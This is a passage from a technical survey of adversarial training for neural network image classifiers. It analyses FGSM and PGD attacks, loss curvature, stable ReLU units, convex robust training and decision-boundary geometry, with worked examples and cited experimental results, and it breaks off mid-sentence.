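The FGSM perturbation is $\delta = \varepsilon s$ with $s = \operatorname{sign}(g)$. At that corner of the box the expansion equals

$$L(x) + \varepsilon\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, s^\top H s .$$

The term $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ measures how steep the loss is. It is the penalty from the linear case with the gradient in place of the weights, so it can vary between inputs. The term with $H$ measures how much the loss curves between the input and the corner.

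### Why minimising the expansion lowers slope and curvature

*SOAR* (2020) uses terms of this kind as a training penalty instead of an attack. The corner that FGSM picks may not maximise the quadratic, and maximising a general quadratic over a box is NP-hard. *SOAR* therefore uses an upper bound, obtained by letting the perturbation range over a Euclidean ball.

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) considers perturbations of Euclidean length at most $\rho$. The expansion can then rise by at most $\rho\|g\|_2 + \tfrac12\rho^2|\lambda|$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue of $H$ with the largest absolute value. The paper concludes that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the sum of slope and curvature, but lowering this bound need not lower the sum itself.

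A firmer conclusion follows from the fact that the cross-entropy is never negative. Suppose that the expansion is accurate throughout the box. The loss at the FGSM corner then exceeds the loss at the opposite corner, $x - \varepsilon s$, by exactly $2\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. If training has brought the loss at the FGSM corner down to $\eta$, then

$$\varepsilon\|g\|_1 \le \eta/2 .$$

If the loss at $x$ is also at most $\eta$, the curvature term must lie between $-\eta$ and $\eta$. So a low loss at both points forces a small slope and a small curvature along $s$, and strong downward curvature cannot offset a steep slope. With a loss of 0.1 at a budget of 8/255, the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm is at most 1.6, spread over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image.

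This bounds the curvature of the loss rather than the logits, and only in one direction. The cross-entropy flattens when the margin is large, so a confident network can have a flat loss even when its logits are steep.

### Where the expansion fails

The expansion is inaccurate even for a linear classifier when the budget is large. With two classes and a margin of 2, the logistic loss is 0.127. If the attacker can lower the margin by 1, the true worst-case loss is 0.313 and the expansion gives 0.299. If the attacker can lower it by 4, the true loss is 2.127 and the expansion gives 1.444. FGSM finds the exact worst case both times, so an inaccurate expansion does not imply that the inner maximization is hard.

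Inside one affine piece of a ReLU network, only the cross-entropy formula bends the loss. If the network gives class $j$ the probability $p_j$, and the logit of class $j$ changes at rate $r_j$ along $s$, then

$$s^\top H s = \sum_j p_j r_j^2 - \Big(\sum_j p_j r_j\Big)^2 .$$

This is the variance of the rates under the predicted probabilities, so it is never negative, and it is zero when the network is certain of one class. A kink just outside the piece does not affect it. *SOAR* assumes a twice-differentiable loss, so for a ReLU network $H$ has to represent a finite difference over a step about as long as the perturbation.

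Far from $x$, the gradient at $x$ also becomes a poor predictor of the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues found that the correlation between adversarial perturbations and the gradient weakened as the perturbation budget grew. Some perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient, so the linear approximation at $x$ predicted that they would lower the loss.

The expansion fails entirely for masked solutions, because their loss is low at $x$ and at the FGSM corner but high in between, and no non-negative quadratic has that shape.

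After multi-step training, the quadratic model may describe the loss better. *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability* (2020) builds an attack from this model and argues that it should fool robust networks about as often as PGD does, because robust networks had more regular losses in earlier experiments.

### Stable units

The expansion replaces the network by a smooth function. A ReLU network is exactly affine on the box when all its hidden units are stable, and with one hidden layer this is easy to check. Over the box, a unit's input $w^\top x + b$ takes every value within $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ of its value at $x$, so the unit is stable exactly when

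$$|w^\top x + b| \;\ge\; \varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

Dividing by $\|w\|_1$ gives a geometric version, in which the unit's kink must be at least $\varepsilon$ away from $x$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

Take the input $x = (0.4, 0.1)$ and two units, A and B.

| Unit | Weights and bias | Input at $x$ | Range at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Range at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(1, -1)$, $0.5$ | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.4 |
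| B | $(0.5, 0.5)$, $-0.35$ | −0.1 | −0.2 to 0 | −0.4 to 0.2 |

Both units are stable at a budget of 0.1, although B only just meets the condition. At 0.3, A is still stable but B is not, because the attacker can switch B on.

Let the network's output be the output of A minus five times the output of B, where a positive value means the correct class. At $x$ the output is 0.8. With a budget of 0.1, B stays off on the whole box, so the output is affine there. One gradient step moves the input to $(0.3, 0.2)$ and lowers the output to 0.6, the exact worst case.

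With a budget of 0.3, the same step leads to $(0.1, 0.4)$ and an output of 0.2, so the classifier is still right. But at the corner $(0.7, 0.4)$ unit B is on, the output is −0.2, and the classifier is wrong. PGD misses this corner too if it starts at $x$, because B is off there and contributes nothing to the gradient. If PGD starts from a random point in the box and takes small steps, it finds the corner in about 22% of runs.

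In a deeper network, the condition applies layer by layer. If every unit in the first layer is stable, the inputs to the second layer are affine on the box, so each has an effective weight vector that replaces $w$ in the condition. If all hidden units meet the condition and there are two classes, one gradient step solves the inner problem, as it does for logistic regression.

An affine network with more outputs does not guarantee this. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) points out that even for linear regression with a vector output, finding the worst perturbation means maximising a convex function, which has no simple solution.

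### Does adversarial training produce stable units?

There are two reasons to expect adversarial training to make more units stable, meaning always on or always off within the box. It tends to favour units that stay off, and a unit with a smaller $\|w\|_1$ transmits less of the perturbation, which makes it more likely to be stable. No theorem covers the general case, but *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) found that adversarial training alone significantly increased the number of units that a verifier could prove stable. In one of the three networks, trained with a different robust method for a budget of 0.1, the number of units without such a proof rose sharply as soon as the budget passed 0.102. Training can therefore leave the kinks just outside the box.

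Many units remain unstable, however. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) counted the unstable units of MNIST networks with an exact verifier. At a budget of 0.1, the control network had about 278 unstable units per image over three layers. A network trained with an added penalty on unstable units still had about 101, so neither network is affine on the box.

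*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) added a penalty to the training objective for small distances between training points and their nearest kinks. In a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, the affine regions were small after ordinary training on MNIST and visibly larger with the penalty. A fully connected network can therefore have large affine regions, but this one had them because the penalty directly encouraged them.

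### Convex programs that keep every unit stable

*Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) turned the stability condition into a constraint on training. It built on Pilanci and Ergen's result that the ordinary training problem for a network with one hidden layer and a single output has the same minimum as a convex problem, given a penalty on the squared weights and enough hidden units.

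The convex problem fixes in advance which training inputs switch each unit on. Write $d_k = 1$ if the unit is on for training input $x_k$ and $d_k = 0$ if it is off. Once we know this pattern, the unit's output on the training set is linear in its weights. The program gives every possible pattern its own weight vectors, and it requires each weight vector $v$ to produce its pattern:

$$(2d_k - 1)\, x_k^\top v \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for all } k .$$

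An attacker could change the pattern by moving the inputs. For adversarial training, Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi therefore strengthened the constraint to

$$(2d_k - 1)\, x_k^\top v \;\ge\; \varepsilon\|v\|_1 \quad \text{for all } k .$$

This is the stability condition, applied to every hidden unit at every training input. The network is then affine on each training box, and the inner maximisation has a closed form. For the hinge loss, the worst case at $x_k$ is

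$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k f(x_k) + \varepsilon\|a_k\|_1\big),$$

where $f$ is the network and $a_k$ is its slope at $x_k$. They derived a similar formula for the two-class cross-entropy. The result is the penalised linear objective again, except that each training input can have its own slope.

The program only approximates the original min-max problem. Bai and colleagues proved that its optimal value is an upper bound on the best robust loss. The program minimises the true worst-case loss, but only over networks in which every unit is stable at every training input, and the best robust network may have kinks inside some boxes. In practice the program also includes only a random sample of the patterns, which can raise the optimal value further.

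The treatment of biases also adds some slack. Bai and colleagues absorb the bias by adding a column of ones to the data. If the attacker may perturb that column like any other, the bias counts towards the norm. For unit B at a budget of 0.1, the right-hand side of the condition is then $0.1 \times (1 + 0.35) = 0.135$. The left-hand side is 0.1, so the program would exclude B even though B is stable. Leaving the bias out of the norm would remove this slack.

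An earlier paper, *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (Bai, Gautam and colleagues, 2021), compares a convex program with gradient training on PGD examples. On Mammographic Masses, a medical dataset with five features, the program reached an objective of 0.97 and PGD training reached 0.70. On 600 small images from two CIFAR-10 classes, the program did better, reaching 0.65 against 0.82 for PGD training. The program's value cannot be below the true minimum, so gradient training on these images stopped well above that minimum.

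The constraint also affects linearity between inputs, because no kink may cross any training box. If the inputs are single numbers and neighbouring training points lie less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, their boxes overlap and leave no room for a kink between them, so the network is one affine function over the whole range of the data. In many dimensions, the boxes usually leave gaps that hyperplanes can pass through, though a larger budget narrows these gaps.

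### Adversarial training as a penalty on the operator norm

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved a related equivalence for deep networks. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the logits at $x$, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the individual logits. If the whole perturbation ball lies inside one affine piece, then $f(x+\delta) - f(x) = J\delta$. The largest change that the attacker can cause, measured in the $\ell_q$ norm, is

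$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \|J\delta\|_q \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|J\|_{p,q} ,$$

where $\|J\|_{p,q}$ is the operator norm, the greatest factor by which $J$ can stretch a vector. Adversarial training then adds a multiple of this norm to the loss, and the norm depends on the input because $J$ does.

Their theorem requires that the ball fit inside one affine piece, that the attack maximise the distance between the clean and perturbed logits rather than the cross-entropy, and that the step size of PGD go to infinity, so that the previous position affects each update only through the gradient. PGD then makes the same updates as the power method, a standard iterative way of computing such norms. This equivalence does not guarantee that either method finds the maximum. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, computing the norm is NP-hard when $q$ is 1 or 2, but when $q = \infty$ it is the largest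 $\ell_1$ norm of a row of $J$.

So the inner problem can be hard even for a network that is exactly affine on the ball. Roth and colleagues gave this as a reason why training against a single gradient step protects poorly. One step amounts to one iteration of the power method, which is usually too few to get close to the most damaging direction. Unlike the masked solution, this failure requires no curvature.

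The theorem assumes local linearity, so it cannot explain why it arises. Roth and colleagues studied this question experimentally with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They measured the distance between the last hidden layer's activations at $x + z$ and the values predicted from the Jacobian at $x$, as $z$ grew in random and in adversarial directions. The deviation was much smaller after PGD training than after ordinary training, and it stayed small up to about the budget used in training. Networks trained with the operator-norm penalty instead of an attack were about as linear as those trained on PGD examples, which suggests that lowering the slope around the data goes together with local linearity.

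This measurement depends on scale. Halving all the activations would halve the deviation without making the network any more linear, and PGD training does reduce the slope. The second measurement, the fraction of units that keep their on/off state when noise moves the input, does not have this problem. Adversarial training substantially increased this fraction around test images but had no effect on it around random points in the input space, so the network became more linear only near the data.

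### Deep networks without shortcut connections

The evidence so far concerns convolutional networks or networks with a single hidden layer. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, studied deep fully connected networks with random initial weights and in early training. They compared networks with and without shortcut connections, which many modern networks use to add a layer's input to its output.

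In a ReLU network without shortcuts, each layer multiplies the expected squared gradient by $\sigma^2/2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the weights multiplied by the width. Standard initialisation sets $\sigma^2 = 2$, so the factor is 1. The team proved that how far an attacker can move the output has an upper bound proportional to $\varepsilon(\sigma^2/2)^{L/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget and $L$ is the number of layers. If training minimises this bound, as they assumed, $\sigma^2$ falls steadily at a rate proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the width.

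The fall in $\sigma^2$ matters more in deeper networks. If $\sigma^2$ drops by 10%, the squared gradient over 20 layers drops by a factor of about eight. With enough layers, the gradient vanishes and training stops. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, a network with 20 layers of 256 units could not fit the training data, but one with 512 units per layer could. Ordinary training succeeded at every depth and width tested. Shortcut connections carry the signal around each layer, so the gradient survives even when the weights are small. A measure of the network's capacity also provably falls during adversarial training, and greater width slows the fall.

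The result is relevant to constant networks, because a deep network's output approaches a constant as its weights shrink, but it is not about linearity. Multiplying a unit's weights and bias by the same number leaves the stability condition unchanged, so a network can become flatter without losing any kinks. If only the weights shrink and the bias stays fixed, the condition becomes easier to meet, until each unit with a non-zero bias is permanently on or off.

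Kumano and colleagues say that their theory covers only early training and large widths. They also measured only a small effect in wide networks. In their 10-layer networks with 1,000 or more units per layer, $\sigma^2$ fell by at most about 0.1% over 2,000 steps.

They proved that the Jacobian of a random network has the same distribution at every input. But they note that the Jacobians at two different inputs can still differ, so this result does not imply that the network is globally linear.

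### If the slope is the same at every input

Suppose that a two-class network does have nearly the same slope everywhere, so that

$$f(x) = w^\top x + b + r(x), \qquad |r(x)| \le \tau$$

for all inputs from the data distribution and all perturbed versions of them. One perturbation, $-y\,\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(w)$, then serves a whole class. It lowers the margin to within $2\tau$ of the true worst case at every input. The logistic loss changes by no more than the margin does, so the min-max objective differs from the closed-form objective of the linear classifier $(w, b)$ by at most $\tau$. An attacker who searches separately for each input gains almost nothing, and the adversary's whole effect is the norm penalty inside the loss.

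The network's robust loss is therefore at most $\tau$ lower than that of the best linear classifier. Above the budget at which the best linear classifier becomes constant, a near-linear network has a robust loss of at least $\log 2 - \tau$ on two equally common classes.

With more than two classes, using one perturbation per class is only an approximation. If the logits are affine with weight vectors $w_j$, the gradient of the loss with respect to an input of class $y$ is $\sum_j p_j(w_j - w_y)$. This gradient depends on the predicted probabilities $p_j$, so a 4 that resembles a 9 and a 4 that resembles a 7 can receive different perturbations.

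Adversarial training does not always make a network near-linear. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) proved in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* that adversarial training of a wide two-layer ReLU network reaches an arbitrarily low loss on attacked training inputs. The inputs must have unit length and be well separated relative to the perturbation, but the labels can be any numbers between −1 and 1. With more training points than input coordinates, no affine function can fit every such labelling, so the trained network cannot be near-linear in general.

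Their proof compares the trained network with a sum of bumps, one for each training point. Each bump is nearly flat around its own point and close to zero at the others. Goodfellow and colleagues had described a network of this kind, locally linear but far from globally linear.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, gave an argument that supports the same conclusion, based on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. A class that can robustly fit any labels on $n$ points must have a VC dimension of at least the order of $nd$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Linear classifiers have a VC dimension of only $d + 1$. Both papers study very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, and their results reveal little about networks of ordinary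 width, which may lack the capacity to build the bumps.

### Tests for a trivial inner problem

The gap between FGSM and PGD is a sharper test when PGD starts from many random points. If the highest loss PGD finds matches the FGSM loss at nearly every input, one step solves the inner problem in practice. A low FGSM loss alone does not rule out a masked solution, because masked solutions have one too. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that FGSM examples made on a network with a masked solution are easy to classify even for other networks that have had no adversarial training. If FGSM examples no longer fool an independent network, the attack has probably stopped finding harmful directions.

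A cheaper test looks only at the point where the attack ended. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) uses a quantity called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, to judge whether an attack has approximately solved the inner problem. If $g'$ is the gradient at the attacked point $x + \delta$, then for the $\ell_\infty$ box

$$\text{FOSC} = \varepsilon\|g'\|_1 - \delta^\top g' .$$

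This is the largest further increase that the tangent at $x + \delta$ predicts for any move that stays inside the box. It is zero when no such move would increase the tangent's value.

FOSC cannot rule out a higher maximum elsewhere. In the example with units A and B at a budget of 0.3, the gradient at the FGSM corner has the same signs as at $x$, so FOSC is exactly zero, but the true worst case is at another corner. Counting unstable units gives a stronger guarantee, since one step is provably exact if there are none and the problem has two classes. However, the count can overstate the problem, because a unit with a tiny outgoing weight can be unstable without making any difference.

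None of these tests measures global linearity. One way to measure it is to fit a single affine function to the logits by least squares, on clean and on attacked test inputs, and compute how much of the logits' variation the fit leaves unexplained. Another is to compare gradients at different inputs. These should be gradients of a logit gap rather than of the loss, because in a two-class problem the loss gradient changes sign with the label.

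The most direct test of near-linearity is to average the gradient of the logit gap over one class, turn the average into a single FGSM perturbation, and add it to every image in the class. If this perturbation does as much damage as PGD attacks computed separately for each image, the adversary amounts to a norm penalty. If the separate attacks do much more damage, the gradient still varies enough between images to matter.

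### What researchers have measured in fully connected networks

The FGSM–PGD comparison is possible for the small networks of Bai, Gautam and colleagues, which have one fully connected hidden layer. These networks have at most 72 hidden units for the two CIFAR-10 classes and at most 240 for Mammographic Masses. The table gives their accuracy on attacked test data.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, two classes: FGSM | PGD | Mammographic Masses: FGSM | PGD |
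|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no attack | 47.1% | 45.6% | 57.8% | 52.8% |
| Gradient descent on PGD examples | 62.5% | 62.4% | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Convex program, no attack | 0.5% | 0.4% | 43.4% | 31.1% |
| Convex program with stable units | 67.0% | 66.8% | 75.7% | 75.7% |

PGD training shrank the gap between the two attacks from 1.5 points to less than 0.1 on the images, and from 5.1 to 1.8 on the medical data. The stability constraint nearly eliminated the gap on both. This is direct evidence that adversarial training made these fully connected networks behave more linearly inside the box. The evidence is limited because the networks are tiny, the tasks have two classes, and PGD always started at the clean input, so it can miss a worst case that lies beyond a kink.

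*Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022) tested local linearity less directly. Its theory of adversarial training assumes that no unit switches on or off during the attack. The paper compared the predicted effect of training with the measured effect in sixteen adversarially trained ReLU networks, both with real perturbations and with the units forced to keep their original states. It reports that the theory fits in both cases, so the units that do switch seem to have only a modest influence on the quantity it predicts.

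Global near-linearity has weaker support. It holds exactly in special cases, such as the one-dimensional network whose training boxes overlap. Larger budgets and narrower networks should bring networks closer to it, because larger budgets leave fewer places for a kink and narrower networks have less capacity to use one. But this is at most a tendency, and it remains a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks end up close to one affine function after adversarial training. None of these studies fitted a single affine function to such a network and reported the error.

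Some evidence goes against the idea that adversarial training makes these networks nearly linear overall. Roth and colleagues found larger affine regions only around the data, and the slope could still differ in every region. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) still found curvature in the decision boundaries of adversarially trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Fully connected networks also don't start out nearly affine, so adversarial training can't simply preserve that state. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), such networks began ordinary training on MNIST with about as many affine pieces along a line as they had neurons, and the number dipped only slightly before recovering.

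## What measurements of linearity say about robustness

Researchers who measured linearity mostly found that networks that resist adversarial attack respond more linearly to their inputs than ordinary networks do. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to too much linearity, but if that were the full explanation, the resistant networks should be less linear.

### Counting affine pieces exactly

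Sotoudeh and Thakur count the affine pieces along a segment between two inputs exactly, by computing where each unit's input crosses zero. The input to a first-layer unit changes at a constant rate along the segment, so if it is $q$ at one end and $r$ at the other, with opposite signs, it crosses zero a fraction $q/(q-r)$ of the way along. In their age-and-income example, one unit's input runs from −1 to 2, so the crossing is at one third. Between neighboring crossings the first layer's output is affine, so the same calculation works for the second layer within each piece, and so on up to the output.

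With $l$ ReLU layers of $d$ units each, a line can pass through at most about $d^l$ linear pieces. In practice the number is far smaller because most units never switch along the line. The method often took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

Using MNIST and CIFAR-10, Sotoudeh and Thakur drew one line from a test image to an FGSM example that the network misclassified, and another from the same image to a random perturbation of the same size. They took the linear explanation to assume that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on the same affine piece. Instead the lines crossed many pieces, and the FGSM lines usually crossed more than the random ones. In one of the two sets of results, the ratio of piece density in the FGSM direction to that in a random direction was as follows.

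| Training method | Median ratio | Middle half of the lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 0.99 to 1.76 |
| PGD examples | 1.22 | 0.97 to 1.51 |
| DiffAI | 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.38 |

DiffAI trains a network on guaranteed bounds for its outputs over the whole box, instead of on individual adversarial examples. Robust training reduced the number of linear pieces by up to fivefold, and the reduction was larger with DiffAI than with PGD examples. The reduction agrees with Roth and colleagues' finding that more units keep their state around test images after adversarial training. Sotoudeh and Thakur do not name the architectures behind these counts, so it is unclear whether the figures apply to fully connected networks. They also leave open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness reduces the pieces, or something else causes both.

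### Whether the counts refute the linear explanation

Sotoudeh and Thakur refuted the strict version of the linear explanation, in which the image and the adversarial example lie in the same linear piece of the network. They concluded that they had falsified the explanation's core assumption, but the explanation requires only a large first-order rise in the loss, which can occur even when the path between the two points crosses many pieces.

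The number of linear pieces in the loss along the path to the FGSM example is a poor guide to whether FGSM works. Suppose the loss starts out rising at a rate of 3 along a path of length 1, so that the tangent predicts a total rise of 3. If the path crosses 100 evenly spaced kinks, each of which raises or lowers the rate by 0.03 at random, the loss has 101 pieces, yet its total rise typically differs from the prediction by only about 6%. If the path instead has a single kink a tenth of the way along, after which the loss is flat, the loss has two pieces and rises by only 0.3.

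The higher count in the FGSM direction is also compatible with the linear explanation. A unit switches when the perturbation moves its input past zero. Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel in that input. FGSM follows the gradient, which is a weighted sum of the units' own weight vectors, so it moves many of their inputs further. This makes the attack effective and also makes it cross more kinks.

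The average gradient discrepancy of more than 250% is more serious evidence, but only its component along the perturbation affects the loss. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, a random vector 2.5 times as long as the original gradient is nearly orthogonal to the FGSM direction. If the gradient's entries are roughly Gaussian, adding such a vector would change how fast the loss rises along the path by about 6%. Real gradient changes are not random, since each unit that switches has weights with some component along the path, so the true error is probably larger. The 250% figure is therefore compatible with either a good or a bad tangent approximation.

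A direct test would compare the rise in loss that the tangent predicts with the actual rise. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not report this comparison, but all the FGSM examples in their test fooled the network, so the loss had risen a good deal by the end of every path.

### Curvature before and after adversarial training

Curvature gives little weight to faint kinks, unlike a count of pieces. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured curvature for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They trained each network normally, then continued training the same network on adversarial examples for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10 or 10 on SVHN. This separated the effect of the adversarial examples from other differences between training runs.

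$H$, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input, has 3,072 eigenvalues for a CIFAR-10 image, and each is the curvature along one direction. The team estimated $Hz$ for a direction $z$ from the gradients at $x$ and at $x + hz$, with a step $h$ long enough to cross kinks in the loss.

In the original network, only a few of the sorted eigenvalues, averaged over 100 test images, were large, and the extra training reduced them strongly. Plots of the loss around an image also looked smoother after this training.

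The change affected how well different attacks worked. The table gives the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at a budget of 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. The DeepFool attack repeatedly steps to where the linearised classifier would change its prediction.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

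The gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD shrank from 37.8 points to 4.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted the odd consequence that the robust network is harder to fool but can be fooled with a less sophisticated attack. We can also use the table to judge the linear explanation. One gradient step already fooled the original network on more than half of the images, so the first-order rise in the loss was large. But PGD fooled it on nearly all of the rest, so the loss was far from linear over the box.

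### How curvature limits the distance to the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then asked what lower curvature does for robustness. They considered two classes and replaced the loss near $x$ by its quadratic approximation. The classifier makes a mistake when the loss exceeds a threshold, which is $\log 2$ for the logistic loss. Let $c$ be the gap between the threshold and the loss at $x$, $g$ the gradient, $\nu \ge 0$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$, and $u$ the corresponding direction, a vector of length 1. Write $D(s)$ for the distance at which a quadratic with initial slope $s$ and curvature $\nu$ has risen by $c$:

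$$D(s) = \frac{\sqrt{s^2 + 2\nu c} - s}{\nu},$$

or $c/s$ if there is no curvature. The shortest perturbation that reaches the threshold then has a Euclidean length between $D(\|g\|)$ and $D(|g^\top u|)$.

The lower bound holds because a perturbation of length $\alpha$ raises the quadratic by at most $\|g\|\alpha + \tfrac12\nu\alpha^2$. If this is less than $c$, the classifier is still correct. The upper bound comes from moving along $u$, the direction of greatest curvature, until the quadratic reaches the threshold. This perturbation causes a misclassification, so the shortest one that does so cannot be longer.

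If $\|g\| = 1$, $c = 1$ and $g^\top u = 0.5$, the distance to the boundary is between 1 and 2 with no curvature, between 0.62 and 0.78 with $\nu = 2$, and between 0.36 and 0.40 with $\nu = 10$. Curvature brings the boundary closer because the loss rises increasingly fast as the input moves. Doubling the gradient also brings it closer, and would halve both bounds if there were no curvature and the angle between $g$ and $u$ stayed the same.

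The two bounds coincide when $g$ points along $u$. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the cosine of the angle between $g$ and $u$ averaged 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. One would expect a high value if the network had become locally linear, because with two classes and affine logits, the only curvature comes from the loss formula and lies exactly along the gradient.

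The bounds describe the quadratic approximation, which can be far from the real loss. For example, if a linear classifier has a weight vector of length 1, an input with margin 4 is at distance 4 from the boundary. The logistic loss is nearly flat at this input (its slope and curvature are both about 0.018), and the quadratic approximation puts the boundary at a distance of about 7.8. A network can therefore have low loss curvature simply because it is confident. This probably does not explain the measurements, because ordinary networks are usually more confident on clean images than adversarially trained ones, so confidence should lower the measured curvature of ordinary networks more.

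### Penalising curvature instead of attacking

Low curvature might be a by-product of adversarial training and not a reason for its success. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks for low curvature without using adversarial examples. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$. This sum equals the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ over random Gaussian vectors $z$, but estimating it well would need many gradients. Since only a few eigenvalues are large and the gradient points near the most curved direction, they used one vector instead of many:

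$$\text{penalty} = \big\|\nabla L(x + hz) - \nabla L(x)\big\|^2, \qquad z = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L(x))}{\|\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L(x))\|}.$$

The vector $z$ points from the image toward the FGSM example. Adversarial training lowers the loss at a perturbed input, whereas CURE makes the gradient at that input match the gradient at the clean input.

The networks had ordinary training first, then 20 epochs with the penalty. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean images and against 20-step PGD with a budget of 8. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues.

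| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28×10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28×10, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN with a budget of 12, CURE raised ResNet-18's accuracy against 10-step PGD from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training.

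A penalty on the gradient could make gradient-based attacks fail without making the network robust. Two checks suggest that the robustness is real. On the wide network, PGD with 40 or 100 steps lowered accuracy only to 41.1%. SPSA, an attack that does not use gradients, was weaker and left accuracy at 44.5%. The two attacks found perturbations of similar strength for nearly all of a batch of 1,000 images.

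The experiment is good evidence that reducing curvature accounts for much of what adversarial training achieves. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' stronger claim, that it is the driving effect, is harder to establish because the penalty does not isolate curvature. Dividing all the logits by ten would also reduce the absolute difference between the gradients at the two points, and a smaller slope can itself bring robustness. CURE also fell short of adversarial training by 7.4 points on the smaller network and 4.4 on the larger. The team suggested that higher-order effects, or a poor choice of $h$ and the penalty weight, might explain the shortfall.

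### The shape of the decision boundary

The curvature of the decision boundary does not depend on the scale of the logits. If $F$ is the difference between two logits, the boundary between their classes is the set where $F = 0$. Its curvature along a unit direction $v$ tangent to the boundary is $-v^\top \nabla^2 F\, v / \|\nabla F\|$, up to a sign convention. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator equally.

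*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* measures the curvature of the decision boundary for an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. A ReLU network's boundary is flat except at kinks, so the researchers used ELU units, a smooth alternative. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the predicted label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on until they had 50 perpendicular directions. For 50 images, they measured the curvature where the first ten directions met the boundary.

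Adversarial training moved the decision boundary away from the images and flattened it. The flattening was greater close to the images than further away, and the adversarially trained and ordinary networks differed more within the attack directions than within random ones. Near the images, the ordinary network's boundary tended to bow away from the image. The training method influenced the results much more than the architecture did.

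The distances are also evidence about linearity. At a Euclidean perturbation length of 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, the ordinary network's accuracy was 1.9% along the first direction and still only 10.5% along the tenth. The robust network's was 79.9% and 90.8%, the latter equal to its accuracy on clean images. A classifier with ten classes and affine logits has at most nine flat boundaries around an image. Nine perpendicular directions are enough to exhaust them, and no direction perpendicular to all nine reaches a boundary. The researchers found 50 perpendicular directions that reach a boundary for every image they tested, in both networks. Inexact searches and the limits on pixel values could account for a few extra directions, but at a length of 0.25 the ordinary network is probably not close to affine. The robust network had few boundaries that near, so it could still be nearly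 affine inside its training budget of 0.5.

*Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimates how much decision boundary lies near the training data, rather than how much the boundary bends. The authors drew 100,000 random points near the training images and measured the fraction that had an FGSM example within a tiny distance. For a thin enough layer around the boundary, this fraction is proportional to the boundary's surface volume. In convolutional networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the volume was smallest at or just before the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. In fully connected networks, the relationship varied with the dataset and the optimiser. The paper compares boundary volume with accuracy on clean images, so it does not show that networks with less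 boundary are more robust.

Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, measured how sharply a video's path turns inside a network by computing the angle between successive frame-to-frame differences in a layer. Adversarially trained image classifiers had straighter paths than ordinarily trained ones, and among ResNet-50 models for CIFAR-10 the straighter ones kept more accuracy under attack. Networks built to withstand blur, noise or shifts of the image did not straighten the paths in the same way. A straight path in a layer does not mean that the network is linear in the box around a frame, because successive frames usually differ by more than an adversarial perturbation and the path is already curved in pixel space.

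### Slope, margin and curvature

The measurements are consistent with the linear explanation once the slope of a network is separated from its curvature. Take two classes, and let $M(x)$ be the margin, the correct logit minus the other one. Suppose that everywhere in the box around $x$ the tangent predicts the margin to within $\tau$. The smallest margin in the box is then within $\tau$ of $M(x) - \varepsilon\|\nabla M(x)\|_1$. No perturbation changes the prediction if

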